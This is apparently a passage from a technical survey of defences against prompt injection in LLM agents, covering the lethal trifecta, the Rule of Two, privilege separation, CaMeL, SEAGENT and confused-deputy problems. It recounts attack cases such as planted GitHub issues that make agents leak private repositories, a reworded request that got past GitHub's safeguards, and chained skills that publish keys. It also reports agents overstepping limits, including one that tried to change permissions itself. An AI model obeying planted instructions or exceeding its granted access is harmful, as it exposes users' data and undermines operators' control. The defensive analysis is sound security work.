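Most advice for agents replaces detailed labels with a few yes-or-no properties. Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that tells it to find the data and send it out. Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three, because an attacker will keep trying until they find the 1% of attacks that a filter misses. The ability to communicate externally is usually the easiest to remove.

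In the workspace, strangers can write the text of tickets and web pages, so read_ticket supplies both private data and untrusted content, and fetch_url supplies both untrusted content and a way to send data out. Of the editor's 12 risky pairs, the six that include read_ticket or fetch_url have the full trifecta. All three of the viewer's risky pairs do too, even though a viewer cannot change any documents.

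An agent that may send data only to approved sites can still leak it if an attacker can receive data at one of those sites. Willison describes an attack on Salesforce's agent, whose list of trusted sites included an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and received customers' details from the agent. In Google's coding tool Antigravity, the default list included a site where anyone can create an address and collect whatever is sent to it.

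The trifecta resembles a rule that the developers of Chromium, the software behind Google's browser, have used since 2019. Their code may combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies the same pattern to agents. As Parkinson and colleagues state it, a session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and the ability to communicate externally or change state. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes deleting a file as well as sending one.

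The Rule of Two is useful against attackers who want to steal data, but an agent with only two of these properties can still do serious harm. An agent that can read web pages and delete documents, but has no access to sensitive data, satisfies the rule. A planted instruction could still make it delete the documents. The agents that published screenshots had no attacker, so access to private data and an outward channel were enough to cause harm.

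After discovering a flaw in Claude Code, which Anthropic has since fixed, Microsoft (2026) set a stricter threshold in its advice on automated GitHub workflows. It recommends treating a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted content and also has any one of three things: secrets, tools for reading files, or an external channel.

### Properties that stay with a session

A rule against combinations has to specify when a property stops counting. If it stops when the agent gives up a permission, the agent can avoid the rule the same way it avoids dynamic separation of duty. It reads the private file, gives up permission to read, and then requests permission to send.

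In Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, the properties stay for the whole session. Let Π be the set of properties of every permission the agent has had since the session began, including those it has returned, and let P be a forbidden set. The program that issues permissions refuses a request with properties R if

P ⊆ Π ∪ R

It makes this check before calculating a price. The multiplier s in that price also depends on Π:

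s = 1 / (1 − |P ∩ Π| / |P|)

Under the Rule of Two, s rose from 1.5 to 3 when the example coding agent gained write access, its second property. A third property would make the price infinite, so no budget could cover it.

A session ends only when the system discards the agent's context, and an agent cannot clear its record by starting a new session. Helpers that an agent starts inherit its properties. Similarly, Brewer and Nash kept one history for each person, rather than one for each combination of person and program, because otherwise someone could open competitors' files by using a different program for each.

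The method is cruder than labels because it records that the session has had access to sensitive data, but not whose data or whether the agent used it. It also loses track of data that leaves the session. If an editor writes a customer's details into a new document and a later session finds it with search_files, the later session's record won't show access to sensitive data unless the file service has marked the document as sensitive. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot track data passed to an unrelated party.

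### Private repositories posted in public

Two of the clearest demonstrations of the trifecta involved GitHub. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs disclosed an attack on agents that used GitHub's official tool server. In *GitHub MCP exploited*, the developer pratikdhanave (2025) recounts that a planted issue in a public repository could make an agent extract data from the user's private repositories. The attack worked against Claude 4 Opus, one of the strongest models at the time. The server alone provided all three parts of the trifecta, so the user did not have to connect anything else.

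A similar problem appeared in July 2026 in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets an agent respond automatically to events in a repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test by the security company Noma. The workflow started when someone was assigned an issue. It could read the issue's text and the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post a comment. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

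None of the tools in this workflow would look dangerous on a list. The agent could not change code, send email or open web pages, but it could send information out by posting comments. The count of 12 pairs leaves out comment tools like this one. Whether a comment sends information out depends on who can read the page where it appears.

GitHub had safeguards against this kind of disclosure, but Levi got past them by rewording the request. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports the researchers' view that no change to the code can fix the problem, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured. Both can be true, since a software update may not be able to make the model ignore every planted instruction, but an administrator could have prevented this leak by removing the workflow's access to private repositories.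 The workflow would seldom need that access to answer a public issue.

### Skills that are harmless separately

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs it. Users often install skills by different authors, and the agent decides which ones to use together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) defines a composite vulnerability as a weakness that arises when skills interact, even though each is harmless or low-risk on its own.

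In one example, a backup skill copies a user's keys into a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site, treating them as error reports. Each skill does its job, but an agent that runs the first and then the second publishes the keys. An instruction planted on a web page could lead the agent to do this without altering either skill.

A skill can declare which tools it uses, but Gandhi and colleagues assume that this declaration does not limit the skill, because the agent's own permissions determine what can run. They also point out that a user who approves two skills separately has not approved every transfer of data between them.

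Their scanner draws a graph of how skills pass data to one another through files, settings and instructions, then looks for paths from untrusted content or secrets to sensitive operations. On a benchmark of 1,325 sets of skills, it found 99.6% of the risky sets, and 98.7% of its warnings were correct. In another experiment, it found 146 of the 267 risky sets using fixed rules alone. It found most of the others only when it also used a language model to infer connections from the skills' instructions.

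In 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories, the scanner found two composite vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed both with working attacks. One linked a skill that retrieves past conversations with a skill that sends Slack messages. The other could disclose an access token. Analysts also confirmed 53 weaknesses within single skills, so an administrator with limited time should probably check individual skills first. The scanner may have missed other composite vulnerabilities because the connections that matter are often implicit in the instructions. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 190 for a user with 20 skills to 780 for a user with 40.

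### SEAGENT's graph of information flows

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which checks combinations of actions while an agent is running. Each tool has labels that describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is personal or untrusted. During a task, SEAGENT draws a graph with an arrow for each call and each result. Before a tool runs, SEAGENT compares the graph with a list of forbidden paths.

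One SEAGENT policy blocks send_email if the agent has already used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks write and execute operations of moderate or high sensitivity after the agent has read unfiltered external content. Two more cover untrusted databases and untrusted agents. A policy can refuse the call or prompt the user, and SEAGENT allows any call that no policy matches.

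On the AgentDojo benchmark, planted instructions succeeded in 39.14% of cases against an unprotected agent. With SEAGENT, none succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that keeps tools apart from one another, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 0.82%, but between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded when the planted text was in a database that IsolateGPT's planning model consulted.

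Ji and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary work with API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, by comparing each agent's calls with the correct ones.

| Tools needed for the task | Correct calls, unprotected | Correct calls, SEAGENT | Legitimate tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

The number of correct calls was higher in some comparisons and lower in others, and the differences may be mostly due to chance. In a separate test that also used SEAGENT's memory system, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%.

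Only two tasks were wrongly flagged. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the new label would also let through an attack planted there.

The false alarm rate is low partly because API-Bank tasks seldom require the paths that SEAGENT forbids. Ji and colleagues do not report how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed under the same policies. They also tested teams of agents, but with the policies switched off, so those results don't show how much the policies hinder the agents' work.

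The four policies would leave most of the workspace's 12 pairs open. The personal-data rule applies only to send_email, so it covers at most three of them. Suppose the viewer reads a ticket and then puts the customer's phone number in an address for fetch_url. If the company has labelled fetch_url as a read tool, no policy matches and SEAGENT allows the call. Ji and colleagues present the policies as a starting point, and an administrator could add one that blocks every external tool after the agent reads personal data. But then the viewer couldn't look up a web page after opening a ticket, even to check a delivery date.

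### When the task needs the combination

Useful work often requires what these rules forbid. To answer Lopes by email, the agent has to read text that a stranger wrote, use private records and send a message outside the company, so a strict ban on the trifecta would end the service. Chong argues in *Required Information Release* that many systems exist partly to release information, but the usual methods for controlling information flow can express only which releases are permitted, not which are required.

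The company can often narrow a property instead of removing it. If search_files returns only Lopes's records and send_email accepts only Lopes's address, a planted instruction can at worst make the agent send Lopes's own data to Lopes. Restricting the records alone would not have stopped the misdirected email, and if only the address were restricted, a dishonest customer could still request and receive someone else's file. With both restrictions, L contains only Lopes's label, and Lopes's address may receive data with that label.

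A tool that sends requests to outside sites can also be restricted. Willison describes a page-fetching tool from Anthropic that accepts only addresses already in the conversation, which prevents the model from building a new address out of private data. A viewer with this version of fetch_url could follow the links in a ticket but could not add a phone number to a link. Some risk remains because the tool still accepts addresses from search results and other tools.

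These restrictions don't work for every task. The agent that writes to a supplier about the kettle needs to read many customers' tickets, but the supplier isn't allowed to see any of their details. A person could approve the email in a single prompt before the data leaves. SEAGENT can work this way, but it also offers a button to always allow the same path, and a tired employee may press it. The company could also split the task between an agent that reads the tickets and another that writes the email.

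Some forbidden combinations substitute for a missing feature. The developers whose agents published screenshots wanted to show them to reviewers inside the company, and a private place to upload images from the command line would have met that need. Without such a place, a ban on public repositories might have stopped the leak, or it might have led the agents to look for another public site.

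## Separating an agent that reads from an agent that writes

If the company splits the kettle task, one agent reads the customers' tickets and another writes to the supplier. Only the first agent opens the tickets, and it cannot send email, so an instruction planted in a ticket cannot make it email anyone. OpenSSH's developers used the same idea, called privilege separation, to contain attacks on a login program.

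### How OpenSSH divides the work

Before a user logs in, OpenSSH handles network traffic in an unprivileged process that runs under an otherwise unused user ID and sees an empty directory instead of the computer's files. Provos and colleagues assume that an attacker can take complete control of this process, so security depends on what the process can get the privileged monitor to do.

The monitor accepts a short list of requests in a fixed order. It first supplies numbers for setting up encryption and signs the result, each only once. It then looks up a username before checking a password or key. If it receives an invalid request, it shuts down. The monitor checks each password itself, so an attacker who controls the other process can submit guesses but cannot simply report that a login succeeded.

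About two-thirds of OpenSSH's code, including outside libraries, ran without special privileges after the split, and the monitor took only 900 lines. Login times hardly changed (0.775 seconds before, 0.777 after). The split would have limited the damage from several earlier bugs and from some that were still unknown when the developers built it. One of these was in a third-party compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. The split does not stop an attacker from using up the machine's resources or attacking the monitor with malformed requests, which is why the developers kept the list of requests it accepts short.

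### Two roles with no tools in common

In the workspace, a reader agent would open tickets but have no tool that changes or sends anything. A writer agent would have tools such as comment, send_email and issue_refund, but would never see a ticket's text.

The existing roles don't allow this. A reader with the viewer role could send data out through fetch_url, and a writer with the editor role could open the ticket itself. The company needs two new roles such that

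perms(reader) ∩ perms(writer) = ∅

Even then, the writer's own tools must not return text from strangers. If the comment tool returned the whole ticket thread after adding a comment, the writer would read the planted instruction.

Cheng and Tsao tested such a split on an email assistant in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). They first ran 22,899 attacks from a Microsoft competition against a single GPT-5-mini agent that both read and sent email, and 649 of the attacks succeeded. They then repeated those 649 against other designs.

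| Design | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| One agent that first writes a summary with fixed fields | 92 of 649 |
| Separate reader and writer | 2 of 649 |
| Separate reader and writer, summary with fixed fields | 0 of 649 |

These results somewhat overstate the improvement. The 649 attacks are the ones that happened to work the first time, and the original agent would probably have resisted some of them on a second run. The attackers had also written their instructions for a single agent. In the design that stopped every attack, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained planted content, so an attacker who knew about the writer could try to send it instructions through the reader's summaries.

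### What a compromised reader can pass on

OpenSSH's two processes exchange a few fixed requests, but a reader agent's summary can contain anything. If an instruction in Lopes's ticket takes over the reader, the amount of harm depends on what the reader is allowed to send to the writer.

| What the reader sends | What a compromised reader can do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A free-text summary | invent facts, or pass on an instruction | the writer's judgement and permissions |
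| One of four categories, such as "refund request" | choose the wrong category | what the writer does for each category |
| A category and a ticket number | also name another customer's ticket | a check that the host gave the reader that ticket |

A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a choice among four categories carries at most 2 bits. A 500-character summary can carry 4,000 bits at one byte per character, which is enough for detailed instructions.

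Even a 2-bit message from the reader can cost a lot of money. If the writer pays a refund whenever it receives "refund request", a dishonest customer can get one by making the reader choose that category. The writer, or a program in front of it, should check the request against the sales records, just as OpenSSH's monitor checks the password.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader that can send even less. For example, suppose an agent needs to know whether a bug report concerns a particular part of a program. A fixed program fetches the report and starts a new agent that has no network access and none of the main agent's files. The fixed program asks the new agent one question, accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, or no reply, as "unclear". A malicious report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per question to the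 main agent, provided that nothing else, such as the time taken, carries information. The answer can still be wrong, and the arrangement gives no protection if the main agent also opens the report.

They apply the same reasoning to private data leaving a company. One agent can read private source code but has no network access, and it emails questions to a second agent that searches the web. If every message has a fixed length of k bytes and the agents have no other way to communicate, then

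information about the code that can leave ≤ 8k bits per message

however many web pages the second agent fetches. L3M does not yet enforce such a limit.

When there are many documents, a separate sub-agent can read each one. Willison summarises an example from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) in which an agent finds this month's invoices and sends them to the accounting department. Each sub-agent reads one file and returns only true or false for whether it is relevant. A malicious file can make its sub-agent return "true", so a fake invoice might reach accounting, but the file cannot affect the decision about any other file.

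### How much work survives a narrow channel

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measures what agents lose when the reader can send only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from fixed lists. It compares three agents, each built with and without this restriction.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks that succeeded, unrestricted | Attacks that succeeded, restricted |
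|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent's reader scored each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on how relevant it was. The buying agent saw only the number of reviews and the median scores, so a single malicious review could hardly change the result. For meetings, the reader sent a list of time slots. These messages contained nearly everything the task needed.

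A bug report is harder to reduce to fixed values. The reader could send the type of bug, the file and the line numbers, but not the reporter's explanation of what went wrong, and the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. The 0% result covers only attacks that give the agent a new task. A compromised reader could still send the agent to the wrong file, which Jacob and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

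*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows a little free text instead. The reader sees the writer's progress and can send a hint of up to 100 characters about the next step. On bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, the writer completed 62.5% with hints and none without communication, while an ordinary agent completed 61.2%. None of the standard planted instructions succeeded against the pair, compared with 97.0% against the ordinary agent. However, allowing hints gives up the guarantee against planted instructions, because a short one can fit into 100 characters.

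### Placeholders instead of text

An agent that writes often doesn't need to read the text it delivers. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design based on this. A privileged model receives the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools. The controller, an ordinary program, runs the actions and stores the results under names such as $VAR1.

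If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it. The controller stores the email as $VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarise $VAR1, and the controller stores the summary as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model has the controller display $VAR2. The user sees the summary, but the privileged model sees only the two variable names. As an exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to return a choice from a fixed set of categories if the controller checked it.

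Willison called the solution "pretty bad" in the same post. It makes an assistant much harder to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. A compromised quarantined model can also write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a malicious website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness: planted text can change the data used in a plan without changing the plan's steps. Suppose an employee tells the workspace's assistant to send Lopes the contract requested in the ticket, at the address given there. The privileged model plans the right steps: open the ticket, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the contract. If a planted line makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, the controller sends the contract there, even though the privileged model never read that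 line.

### CaMeL and the history of each value

The same researchers published a remedy in 2025, called CaMeL, which Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. For Lopes's contract, the plan might be

```
ticket = read_ticket(4182)
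address = ask_quarantined("Find the reply address", ticket)
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and keeps a record with each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record includes where the value came from and who may read it. If v is a value that the program computes from other values u, its sources include all of theirs:

sources(v) ⊇ ⋃ sources(u)

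Here the address comes from the ticket, which a stranger wrote. A rule for send_email can allow trusted recipients and require the user's approval for any other. If the address is the attacker's, the interpreter doesn't send the email unless the user approves it.

Separating the agent that reads from the agent that writes makes information-flow labels much more practical, because they no longer accumulate over a session. In CaMeL, the planning model never reads the untrusted text, and an interpreter moves values between steps, so the interpreter can label each value separately. For example, an email that uses nothing from a ticket does not get the ticket's label.

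CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone still has to write the rules and that approval requests can still tire users. They say that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but that prompt injection in general is not fully solved.

Hu and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attack succeeded, compared with 41.5% against an ordinary agent, but CaMeL completed only 30.9% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 61.9%. They report that CaMeL's completion rate in the original paper was about 35%, but they had cut the planner's permitted attempts from ten to three to save money. CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before it sees any data, so a current model would probably do much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025.

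*CaMeLoT* later extended CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, so that software can check some properties of a plan before running it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for such agents, with a formally verified interpreter. Comparing the new system with CaMeL revealed gaps in CaMeL's defences. The new agent was tested only on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and it needed weaker protection for some kinds of task.

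*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a whole computer. The planner has no access to the screen, so its plan must cover whatever might appear there. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 24 points where the next step depended on a model's answer, compared with about five calls and two such points on AgentDojo. An attacker who controls that answer cannot add a step but may be able to choose among the steps already in the plan. Longer plans therefore give a compromised reader more influence.

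### AgentSandbox's short-lived agents

An agent that keeps a memory can carry a planted instruction from one task to the next. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with AgentSandbox, which separates a persistent agent from short-lived ones. The persistent agent keeps the user's profile and never contacts outside services. For each task, it starts a short-lived agent that deals with those services and disappears when the task ends.

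One component gives the short-lived agent only the personal data its task requires. An agent that searches for flights, for example, does not need the user's social security number. A firewall checks messages to and from outside services, and a filter checks the result before the persistent agent receives it.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate with GPT-4o from 44.4% to 4.3%. The 44.4% figure is calculated from the results for the benchmark's four areas, but the paper's text gives 58.8%. Agents completed 82.0% of ordinary tasks with AgentSandbox and 83.8% without it.

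The short-lived agent both reads strangers' text and acts on it, so an instruction planted in that text can still make the agent misuse whatever the task requires, such as a payment tool. AgentSandbox limits how long that agent stays compromised and how much information it has. The filter that protects the persistent agent relies on policies written as prompts, which offer no guarantee.

### Planner, gate, executor and auditor

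The designs so far restrict what reaches the agent that acts. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) instead assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, and separates proposing an action from approving it and carrying it out. The agent, called the planner, proposes an action. A policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, then allows the action, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor checks the approval again and runs the action, and an auditor later reviews the log.

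Jing tested eight variants on 313 cases: 54 legitimate actions, 74 openly dangerous ones, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action, 31 attempts to alter an action or reuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults. The main attack success rate covers the 117 disguised actions that could run. Comparing five of the variants shows where the improvement came from.

| Variant | Disguised actions that got through |
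|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles, with a check that the approved file is unchanged | 30.8% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox produced the last reduction, from 30.8% to 7.7%. It blocked actions that the gate had failed to recognise, for instance because the agent had written a protected folder's path in an unusual form. It also caused all the wrongful refusals, six out of 54 legitimate actions (11.1%). The gate allowed writes to some folders that the sandbox blocked, so a company could avoid some refusals by matching the two sets of limits.

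The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran suitable attacks against the real sandbox, five of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five the simulation had predicted. The close match between the percentages is therefore weak evidence that the simulation was accurate. One real attack deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox did not block deletions on a different disk volume.

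As with a reader and a writer, the separation between the gate and the executor depended on what passed between them. In an early version, the gate approved a description of the action, and the agent could then replace the file that the executor would run. Two of seven such replacements deleted a test file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents and letting the executor use each approval only once. The check on the approved file raised the share of altered or reused approvals that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%, but it did not affect disguised actions.

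The auditor depends on a complete log. When two programs wrote to the log at once, 9.7% of records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.3% did. In later tests with a lock on the file, no records were lost.

### The same rules as a prompt

Jing also tested whether a model could replace the gate. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each model judge 150 of the cases, five times per case. The table uses each model's majority decision.

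| System | Disguised actions permitted | Legitimate actions not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Four roles and sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

These models are recent, but the comparison is harsher on them than it looks. Jing counted a request for approval as permission, because an agent working alone might approve its own request. DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its decisions about legitimate actions, so it was not reckless. All three models might have done much better if an attentive person had answered their requests. The models and the full system were also tested on different samples of cases.

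The models were inconsistent regardless of how Jing counted approvals. Even with the setting that should make answers most repeatable, a model gave the same decision in all five runs for only 49% to 71% of cases. The gate always gives the same decision for the same action and rules.

### Costs of separation

OpenSSH's split had almost no effect on speed, but a second agent means more calls to a language model. Twin Agent cost about twice as much per task as an ordinary agent when hints were limited to 50 or 100 characters. When Eisenach and colleagues had a second model review commands before they ran, each review added about 2.6 model calls and typically 8.6 seconds. The reviews raised the number of calls per attempt by about 85% and had no clear effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

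Development work may cost more than the extra calls. Jacob and colleagues had to do considerable testing to find a suitable set of values for the bug-fixing reader to send. A company would have to repeat this work for each kind of task. A set with too few values also makes the agent less useful. For example, if no value covers a customer who wants both an answer and a refund, the writer will handle only half the request.

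Splitting the work also creates a handoff, and the writing agent may not receive information about what the requesting employee was allowed to do.

### When both agents run the same model

If the reader and writer are copies of one model, text that fools the first may fool the second. For an attack that has to compromise both,

P(attack succeeds) = P(reader fails) × P(writer fails, given that the reader has failed)

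If each agent fails 5% of the time and the failures are independent, an attack that needs both to fail succeeds 0.25% of the time. If the writer always fails when the reader does, the attack succeeds 5% of the time and the second agent adds no protection.

Hu and colleagues came close to testing whether a reader and a writer that run on the same model fail in the same way. Both agents ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers optimised malicious hints against the writer, then planted instructions that told the reader to copy those hints. The reader complied every time in a separate test, but the writer carried out the malicious action in only 11 of 232 full tasks (4.7%). The two agents probably behaved differently because the reader saw the whole bug report, while the writer saw a short hint and a warning not to trust it.

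Another model also screened the hints, and malicious ones got past it in only 57 of the tasks. The writer's 11 failures were among these, so it failed in about one in five tasks where a malicious hint reached it. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks succeeded. The failures seem to be largely random, which helps an attacker who can open many tickets and try again.

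A weakness to planted instructions that both models share matters much less with a fixed list or placeholders, because the planted text never reaches the writer. It matters more when a second model reviews the first one's proposals, since both may find the same bad action reasonable. Using models from different companies may not solve this. Jing tested three models from different companies, and each permitted at least 89% of the disguised actions, although that figure includes requests for approval. Eisenach and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review Claude Opus 5, but they measured the reviewer's cost, not how often it missed an attack. Jing did not test whether agents could cooperate to approve one another's actions.

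For refunds, the company could put a short program between the two agents. The program would accept only a category and the number of the ticket the host assigned to the reader. It would then look up the customer and the purchase in the sales records and pass them to the writer. If both agents misunderstood the same ticket, a customer might still get an undeserved refund, but text in the ticket could not change who received the money.

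## Acting with someone else's authority

Suppose Dana, an employee with the viewer role in the workspace, asks the editor agent to delete an old price list. The host looks up the agent's role, finds that it includes delete_doc and runs the call, although Dana could not have deleted the file directly. If the host checks only the agent's role, anyone who can chat with the agent has an editor's powers. The company's employee roles then limit only what people do without the agent.

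### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the same problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output. One user chose BILL, the file in SYSX that held Tymshare's billing records. The operating system let the compiler overwrite BILL because the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX.

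Hardy could find no good place to add a check. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to every file outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere, and it couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users might have permission to write there. Refusing BILL by name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct when programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the licence.

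The compiler had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it, but it could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. The compiler would have its own capability for STAT, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for BILL could not give the compiler one.

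### Deputies that run on language models

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions. For a user U, a deputy D and a permission p:

p ∉ perms(U), p ∈ perms(D), U sends D a request, and D uses p as a consequence

This definition is too broad. OpenSSH's monitor meets all four conditions whenever it signs a message for a process that cannot read the server's key, even though it was designed to sign such messages. A company may also deliberately let people do through a program what they cannot do directly. Dana's case is different because nobody decided that viewers may delete documents through the agent.

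*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for its administrative work and may answer. The system has identified the employee correctly, so a stronger login would not prevent this.

Surapani and colleagues list three ways agents differ from Hardy's compiler. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and vary between runs. Authority passes through several people, programs and services. The harmful request may arrive inside a document or email instead of as an explicit command. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential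 and pays, because it can identify the caller but not the email that prompted the call.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that lacks permission for an action can often get it done by asking an agent that has permission, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. In some systems, the first agent can also start a new agent with the permission and delegate the action to it.

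### Three rules for combining permissions

A host has three ways to decide what an agent may do for a user. Let u be the user, a the agent and T the task.

| Rule | Permitted tools | Viewer using an editor agent | Owner using a viewer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's permissions | perms(a) | 12 | 4 |
| User's permissions | perms(u) | 4 | 12 |
| What both hold and the task needs | perms(u) ∩ perms(a) ∩ needed(T) | at most 4 | at most 4 |

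Under the last rule (the overlap rule), the agent gets only read_ticket if Dana asks for a summary of one ticket. If she asks it to delete the price list, it gets no tools, because she doesn't have the one tool the task needs.

Checking only the agent's permissions is simple, since the host doesn't need to know who is asking. It is safe if everyone who can instruct the agent is allowed to do everything the agent can, which is seldom true in a company where employees have different roles.

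Checking only the user's permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing records, and it stops Dana from deleting the file. But an agent working for the owner then has all the owner's permissions, and text planted in a ticket can make it misuse any of them. The rule would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording its statistics, because ordinary users had no permission to write to STAT. Similarly, the company may want the agent to keep a log of its actions that employees cannot edit.

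The overlap rule has the same difficulty with logs, so a fixed program should write the logs under its own account. The rule is harder to apply to customers. Lopes, a customer, has no role in the workspace and so shares no permissions with the agent, which means the agent could not open Lopes's ticket even if Lopes asked it to. The company would first have to give customers a narrow permission, such as reading their own tickets.

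When the user and agent have the same role, they have the same permissions, so only the task can further limit what the agent may do. For example, an editor might ask an agent with the editor role to summarise a ticket that contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger. Both roles allow the email, so the host can refuse it only because the summary doesn't require it, and the host can only judge approximately what a task requires.

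The host must also identify the user from the login, not from the conversation. *SudoBench* tests agents on 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair have the same prompt but different authorisation, so the agent should comply in one and refuse in the other. A model cannot get both right from the prompt alone, yet the software that runs current agents doesn't give them the user's permissions.

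### Whether agents should have less access than their users

An agent that signs in as an employee usually gets all of that employee's access. Michael Scott, head of security at the software company Immuta, argues against this in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*. Scott wants companies to trust agents less than the people who use them, because agents complete tasks in ways that nobody anticipated when granting the permissions. One agent may also work for several employees with different access, or start another agent to do part of the job. Scott would give that second agent only the access its part requires.

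Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test seen by Vivek Vuppala, a product developer. The agent's job was to file requests for access. After a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day, the agent unexpectedly tried to change the permissions itself instead of filing a request.

Vuppala recommends delegating "a task, not a role". For example, an employee who needs to see a dashboard would authorise the agent to submit one request, for viewing access to that dashboard only. The record would name the agent, the employee, the dashboard and the permitted action, and the authority would expire if the agent didn't use it. After an approver agreed, a separate service would grant access with a credential the agent never receives. For riskier requests, the employee would confirm with something the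 agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint.

People can be careless or deceived too, so an agent's mistakes don't by themselves justify giving it less access than its user. But an employee normally uses only a few permissions at a time, while an agent can try all of them within minutes, and a stranger can influence which ones it tries by writing a ticket that it reads. The case for less access is weaker when the agent reads only the user's own files and makes changes that the user can easily undo. Restricting it may mainly add approval prompts, which people tend to accept without reading.

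### Credentials that record two identities

A service can apply the overlap rule only if it knows both who made the request and which agent is acting. The OAuth standard has an extension for this. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define how a program can exchange one access token for another, and they distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the file service sees only Dana and cannot tell that an agent is acting. With delegation, the token can name both:

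```
sub:   dana
act:   { sub: workspace-agent }
scope: tickets.read
```

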